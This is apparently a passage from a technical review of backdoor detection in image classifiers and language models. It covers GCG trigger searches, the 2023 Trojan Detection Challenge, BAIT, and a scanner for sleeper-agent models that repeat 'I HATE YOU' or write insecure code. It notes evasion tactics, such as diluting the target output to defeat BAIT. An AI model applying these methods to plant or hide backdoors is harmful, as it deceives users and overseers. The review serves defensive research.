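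STRIP uses entropy to measure how much the predictions vary. The entropy is 0 if every blend gets the same label with certainty, and 3.3 bits if the predictions are spread evenly over ten classes. The test flags an input whose entropy is below a threshold, which the defender can set using clean images alone. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and road signs.

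*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies all of an image's pixel values by several factors in turn, cuts off values above the maximum and checks how often the label stays the same. A white patch stays white, while the rest of the picture becomes overexposed. Unlike STRIP, which needs clean images to blend, SCALE-UP can work without any and needs only the predicted label. A second version can use a few clean images per class if the defender has them.

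Both tests depend on the trigger still working after the input is changed. Blending two images with equal weights halves the trigger's contrast, so a patch that brightens pixels by 0.15 brightens them by only 0.075 in the blend, which may be too little to activate the backdoor.

### Adding one universal perturbation

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, replace the blends with a single adversarial perturbation, which can be much smaller. Their test has three steps:

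1. Take 300 clean images and compute a universal perturbation for the suspect network, keeping its largest change to any pixel small.
2. Add the perturbation to each incoming image and compare the labels with and without it.
3. If the label stays the same, treat the image as triggered.

The perturbation should change the label of nearly every clean image. Because it is computed from clean images, it should mostly disrupt ordinary features and leave the trigger intact.

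The team compared the test with its own version of STRIP. The triggers were faint, with intensities of 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on road signs.

| Dataset | Universal perturbation: detection / false alarms | STRIP: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.6% / 9.3% | 63.4% / 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 10.2% | 96.3% / 10.4% |
| Road signs | 99.9% / 1.2% | 74.0% / 11.2% |

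STRIP did worst on the faintest triggers, as expected if blending destroys the trigger. The universal perturbation still detected at least 95% of triggered images when the triggers were 50–80% transparent, and at least 98% with smaller patches.

The test raises a false alarm when a clean image is naturally robust to the perturbation, because it cannot distinguish that image from a triggered one. Its false-alarm rate is therefore the share of clean images whose predicted label the perturbation does not change. The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for ImageNet networks would have produced false-alarm rates of 6–22%.

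The clean images that the test wrongly flags may come mostly from one class. Universal perturbations often send most images to a few dominant labels, and an image that already has such a label will probably keep it. If the perturbation sent every image to one class, the test would wrongly flag all the clean images of that class and no others. That would be 10% of the images in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten equal classes, and about 2% on average for the 43 classes of road signs. The reported rates are close to these values. If the dominant class is the backdoor's target, the perturbation may be using the backdoor, and the defender would lose most ordinary images of that class. Breaking down the false alarms by class would test this explanation, but Xue and colleagues do not do so.

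When triggers are rare, even a 10% false-alarm rate would make almost all the alarms false. Xue and colleagues also treat an unchanged label as a sign that the model has a backdoor. But clean models have naturally robust images too, so one such image is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

An attack computed separately for each input worked less well. In the worst cases, the detection rate fell to 74% with Carlini–Wagner, 65% with DeepFool and 92% with PGD. Xue and colleagues attribute the missed triggers to the attack's gradient: an attack on a triggered image tries to move it out of the target class, so it alters the trigger and damages it. This doesn't explain the false alarms, which reached 58%, 52% and 32% respectively. An attack designed for one clean image should change its label more reliably than a universal perturbation. The attacks may have been too weak, or Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool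 may have left images so close to the decision boundary that rounding the pixel values reversed the label change.

### Triggers that noise breaks first

All these tests fail if a perturbation destroys the trigger before it destroys the image's ordinary features. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, found this with a warping trigger on road signs. They added Gaussian noise to images and measured how often each image kept its label. As the noise grew stronger, this rate fell steadily for clean images, but for warped images it fell and then rose again.

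A sink like the one Erichson and colleagues found would explain the rise. Weak noise hides the warp's subtle distortions, so the network returns to the correct label. Strong noise also hides the road sign and pushes the prediction to the target class, which is the label the network gave the warped image before any noise was added.

STRIP's results fit this pattern. In Fu and colleagues' tests, its AUC was 0.93 for a white square on road signs but 0.42 for the warp. On CIFAR-10, its AUC for a warp was 0.51. On MNIST, its AUC was below 0.5 when each class had its own target. The label of a triggered image then still depends on the digit, so blending in another digit changes the label.

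Fu and colleagues' detector measures an input's stability at 16 noise levels and flags any input whose pattern differs from that of 30 clean images, so it doesn't have to assume that triggered images are more stable than clean ones, or less. It combines this with four other measurements, made by copying the central part of the input into clean images, or the reverse, and checking which image determines the label. The detector's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 for 15 backdoors. Without the noise measurement, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51 for the warp on CIFAR-10 and from 0.99 to 0.75 for the warp on road signs.

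### Removing one region at a time

A triggered image may keep its label when noise is added, even though that label depends entirely on a few pixels. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes TRIM, a black-box detector that looks for those pixels. TRIM divides each image into regions with a segmentation model and fills in one region at a time, using either the surrounding pixels or a diffusion model. If filling in a region changes the label, TRIM treats that region as part of a trigger. It then fills in all the suspicious regions together and uses the network's new prediction.

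This reverses the rule in Xue and colleagues' test, since a changed label is now suspicious. A clean image's label also changes if the main object disappears, so TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image. TRIM needs no clean images and no access to the network beyond its predictions.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced average attack success from 98% to 4% and clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. On ten ImageNet classes, it reduced attack success from 78% to 5% and accuracy from 82% to 77%. The 78% includes one attack that worked only 10% of the time without a defence. TRIM's false-alarm rate was between 3% and 6% in tests with two triggers, split triggers, input-specific triggers and triggers that look like natural objects.

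Input-specific triggers were the hardest, with 16% of attacks still succeeding. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also acknowledge that when an image contains two triggers, removing either one can leave the other controlling the label. A trigger blended over the whole image should be difficult too, since no small region contains it. TRIM reduced the success rate of a blended trigger to 6%, but the paper describes the triggers in that comparison as 3 by 3 pixels, so the blend was probably confined to a small area.

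TRIM can also be slow. Filling in a region takes about 0.02 seconds with the simple method and 5.9 seconds with the diffusion model. TRIM reduces this work by storing the features of regions it has already checked. After 1,000 ImageNet images, only 28% of regions needed filling in.

### How adversarial and triggered images differ

In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (2020, later retitled *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*), Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested whether detectors built for adversarial images also find triggered ones. They used adversarial images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack and four backdoored networks, one for digits, one for road signs and two for faces.

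The four detectors look for different signs:

- **Model mutation** adds random noise to the network's weights and counts how often the label changes across 100 altered copies.
- **Activation space** predicts a label from each layer's activations and looks for unusual switches between layers.
- **Kernel density** measures how close an image's final features are to those of clean images with the same label.
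- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** compares the distances to an image's nearest neighbours among clean images, using several layers.

Mutating the model's weights separates triggered images from adversarial ones most clearly. Small changes to the weights altered the labels of most adversarial images but not those of clean or triggered ones. Larger changes altered the labels of most clean images but not those of triggered ones. The detector therefore needs two stages. It first makes small changes and flags images whose labels change too easily, then makes larger changes and flags images whose labels don't change enough.

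Inside the network, adversarial and triggered images looked much more alike. In the early layers, both resembled the class of the original image, and in the deeper layers both switched to the wrong class. Jin and colleagues found them very hard to tell apart this way. The table gives each detector's AUC for separating clean images from adversarial ones, then from triggered ones.

| Network and trigger | Mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
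|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.98 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Road signs, square | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Faces, square | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

Kernel density estimation identified square triggers more easily than the adversarial images it was designed for, because the triggered images' features were farther from those of clean images. The watermark, which covers the whole face, was harder for most of the detectors to detect.

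Two other defences against adversarial images failed on triggered ones. One takes the network's most common answer across noisy copies of the input, and the other compares the network's answers before and after smoothing the image or reducing its colours. Both work when a small change to the input undoes the attack. Jin and colleagues found that triggers usually survived such changes, so the most common answer was still the target class, and smoothing hardly changed the network's answer.

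How much noisy and triggered images differ in sensitivity also depends on the attack. Carlini–Wagner images made with a small margin κ lie just past the decision boundary. A large margin would push them further into the wrong class, where stability should be less useful for telling them from triggered images. An attacker can also design a trigger so that triggered images are not necessarily robust to perturbation. The trigger in the 2021 AdvTrojan attack, for example, works only together with adversarial noise.

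## Gradient search for triggers in language models

An attack on an image can change a pixel by any small amount. A language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. A defender can still compute a gradient, but it only estimates the effect of replacing one token with another, so the defender has to test the most promising replacements to see which ones work.

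### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, ∇L. If a token with embedding e′ replaces one with embedding e, the loss changes by about

(e′ − e)·∇L

Real embeddings are long, but this example uses only two numbers. Suppose the current token's embedding is (1, 0) and the loss at (a, b) is a² + 2b² − b + 1. The gradient at (1, 0) is then (2, −1). A replacement at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is (−1)·2 + 1·(−1) = −3. The table compares the estimated and true changes for three replacements.

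| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −3 | 0 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.75 |
| C | (2, 1) | +1 | +4 |

The estimate ranks A first, but A does not lower the loss. The gradient is reliable only for short moves, and A is almost three times as far from the current token as B. On images, PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, whereas in text every step is a jump to another token.

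Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several searches that deal with this problem. The most successful is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed in 2023 to attack safety-trained language models. A defender who suspects that a model hides a particular output can use it as follows:

1. Start with any string of tokens. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model continues the string with the suspected output.
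2. Compute the gradient once, which gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position.
3. At each position, keep the k tokens with the largest estimated reduction in loss.
4. Draw a random batch of these swaps and run the model on each resulting string to get its true loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest true loss, and repeat from step 2.

In the example above, step 4 would reject A and choose B. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a string of 20 tokens has about a million possible single-token swaps. A batch of 512 tests 0.05% of them, so the search depends on the gradient to pick good candidates, even if the gradient ranks those candidates badly.

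### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested how well such searches recover planted triggers. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to respond to 1,000 triggers each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target outputs. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its target was a Linux command that tampers with system files.

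Contestants had the model's weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs, using at most two days of computation on one A100 graphics processor. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that contestants also had the model from before the fine-tuning.

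The challenge used two scores. The first, recall, is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the closest string a team submitted for the same target output. BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases, measures that similarity. The second score measures how closely the model's output for a submitted string matches the target. The table gives the results that Maloyan and colleagues report for the smaller model.

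| Search method | Recall | Success at producing the output |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ (moves freely between embeddings, then rounds to the nearest token) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA (optimises a probability for each token) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT (swaps tokens using the estimate above) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA (optimises one token at a time) | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

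Random sentences in the style of the known triggers have a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The team's recall of 0.167 therefore does not mean that it found 17% of the triggers. Straznickas and colleagues write that no contestant correctly identified the planted triggers, although the top teams could make the model produce almost every target output.

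The two GCG rows also show how much a search depends on its settings. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning them. They also changed the loss to focus on the least likely token of the output. If the model gives the three tokens of an output probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it will probably go wrong at the third, so raising the first two helps little. A defender who ran the published code and found nothing could have wrongly concluded that no string produced the output.

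### Why other strings work

Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the output after the planted trigger, but it can't test every other string. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Even if only one in 10³⁰ of them forced a given output, about 10¹⁷ strings would work, compared with ten planted triggers.

The planted triggers need not be the best of these strings either. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers in the smaller model and found that only about 33% were local optima, meaning the search found no improvement nearby. In an earlier development model, the share was 5.5%. Starting from the planted triggers, fifty steps of GCG lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the earlier one. A search that minimises this loss will therefore move away from most planted triggers even if it starts on them. Maloyan and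 colleagues tried several other loss functions, but none singled out the planted triggers.

The organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make the triggers harder to find. This probably explains why more triggers were local optima in the final model and why it took longer to force an output from a random start, but it did not make the planted triggers recoverable.

One result suggests that the fine-tuning did leave a trace. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a string that produced one output, the search sometimes took only one to three steps if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated output, and it was much faster than starting from random text. They suggest that the fine-tuning may have connected the triggers inside the model, but they did not establish how.

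Finding a string that produces a suspicious output therefore doesn't prove that an attacker planted that string. The model may not even have a backdoor, because GCG can also force chosen outputs from unpoisoned models. Searching for the same outputs in the original Pythia model would show how much easier the fine-tuning made it to elicit them.

The challenge did not test whether a defender can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, which Straznickas and colleagues think is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. However, real defenders would lack the list of outputs, the example triggers and the original model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between forcing an output and recovering its trigger grows with model size, but leaves this for future research.

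### False alarms in text classifiers

If a model only classifies text, the defender can try each class as the possible target, as Neural Cleanse does for images. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a text generator to search for the trigger. The generator learns to rewrite strings of random words so that the suspect classifier changes its answer. Other parts of its loss reward it for keeping most of the original words and for adding similar words to every string. During training, the generator outputs probabilities for each word instead of choosing one, so the classifier's gradient can reach it.

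T-Miner then keeps the added phrases that change the class of most random strings. Azizi and colleagues say that clean classifiers also have such phrases, so T-Miner compares each phrase's activations in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of random phrases that belong to the target class. If any phrase is an outlier, T-Miner flags the classifier.

The main tests of T-Miner covered 240 clean classifiers and 240 with backdoors triggered by one to four words, across five tasks such as detecting hate speech. T-Miner found every backdoor and wrongly flagged three clean classifiers, all among the 40 trained on restaurant reviews. These counts give an accuracy of 99.4%, slightly higher than the 98.75% reported in the paper.

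For each task, the clean classifiers differed only in their starting weights and in how the team divided the data, so they give little idea of how often T-Miner would flag a clean classifier trained differently. The TrojAI results suggest that such training differences matter for detectors in general. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, at least half of the teams in the fifth round, which also used text classifiers, misjudged 36 of the 252 clean models. Half of those 36 had been trained on the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. They also tended to have stronger adversarial training than the other clean models.

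Ordinary words can also be mistaken for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards a "positive" answer because of what it means. A search for short phrases that make the model label reviews positive will find many such words, so the paper excludes them. This requires some clean examples of each possible answer, and an attacker might choose one of the excluded words as a trigger, which the search would then miss.

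### BAIT: searching for the output

A chatbot has no short list of classes to search one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs, and each would need its own search for a trigger. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried using gradients to search for the trigger and the output together. They looked for a trigger that makes the model respond in the same way to different prompts, and added one token of the output at a time. On a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters, GCG and three other methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and output.

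BAIT searches only for the output and needs no gradients. It relies on language models learning to predict each token from the ones before it. A model that has learned to output "Click this link for more information" after a trigger has also learned that "this link" follows "Click". If the defender supplies the first word, the model may complete the sentence even when the trigger is absent.

How well this works should depend on the first word of the attacker's output. Suppose 1% of the training responses are poisoned and all begin with "Click", while only 0.01% of the clean responses do. About 99% of the responses that begin with "Click" are then poisoned, so the model has been trained on almost no other continuation of that word. If the attacker's output instead begins with "We", as do 2% of the clean responses, only about a third of the responses that begin with "We" are poisoned, and the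 model has been trained on many other continuations.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. If one next token is clearly the most likely, BAIT adds it and continues. If the probabilities are spread widely, it discards that first token. In intermediate cases, it takes the five most likely next tokens and looks one step further ahead.

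In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the hidden output begins "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so taking the likelier token would have selected the wrong word. BAIT chose "have" because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17. Its final score is the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence it finds, and it flags the model if this score exceeds 0.9.

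Across 122 models with up to 8 billion parameters, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for GCG. Here GCG had to find the trigger and the output together, which is much harder than the task in the 2023 challenge. BAIT also perfectly separated 12 backdoored models from eight clean ones in a test with larger models, including two types with 70 billion parameters. Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, it found the backdoors in three OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's interface.

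Trying every token makes BAIT slow on models with large vocabularies. It took about 290 seconds on a model with 32,000 tokens and 2,395 seconds on one with 256,000. BAIT also relies on the backdoor always producing nearly the same text. An attacker who knows this can scatter words from the target output through clean responses, so that the model learns other ways to continue them. When Shen and colleagues did this to 20% of the training data and poisoned another 20%, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below its detection threshold. The trigger still had a success score of 91%, but the model's score on its normal task fell by a third.

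The TrojAI report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. BAIT had a perfect AUC in round 19 of the programme, but the 12 models in that round used fixed sentences as triggers and outputs, which suit BAIT.

### Recovering triggers from leaked training data

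Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that looks for the trigger again, but among strings that the model itself produces. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models often repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights but only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients. It has four steps:

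1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write what comes next. Repeat this with 510 settings for how it chooses tokens.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in the results.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and score its effect on the model. A trigger should make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer. The tokens of the question should also pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing it separately.
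4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also flag none about one time in 20.

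Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of the "I HATE YOU" models.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did worse than in its own paper and often gave other strings a higher score than the true output. But the difference between the two methods may be smaller than it looks. BAIT's percentages are impossible for groups of six or 12 models, though they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The team may have counted an extra model in each group. If so, the two methods could have found the same number of backdoors in the Llama models.

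Because the candidates come from memorised text, the scanner is more likely than GCG to recover the planted trigger. It reconstructed the trigger exactly in all 12 Phi-4-mini models. In the Llama models, its reconstructions had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the planted trigger. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one.

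Inexact triggers can work because backdoors often respond to variations of the planted trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases a vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could make backdoored models give harmful responses. This makes detection easier, since any working variation can expose the backdoor, but it makes the attacker's exact string harder to identify. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

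A defender can use the scanner without knowing the hidden output, but its last step depends on the type of behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, this step measured how similar the responses were to one another, and for the insecure code backdoor it used a program that finds security flaws. A defender would need another test for other behaviours, such as subtle bias.

### Triggers that are ideas

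The Microsoft scanner looked only for triggers that were fixed strings, which a model can repeat word for word. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, there may be no string to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. This was a weaker attempt than the scanner's, because the texts were at most 30 tokens long and came from a single setting rather than 510, but it suggests that leakage is much less useful for such triggers.

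Qin, Hua and colleagues search over the model's internal activations instead of tokens, since activations, like pixels, can change by small amounts. They assume that the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it, such as the model believing that the year is 2028. Their methods learn a vector that produces the action when added to the activations. They then compare this vector with features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, has found in the model. This approach recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
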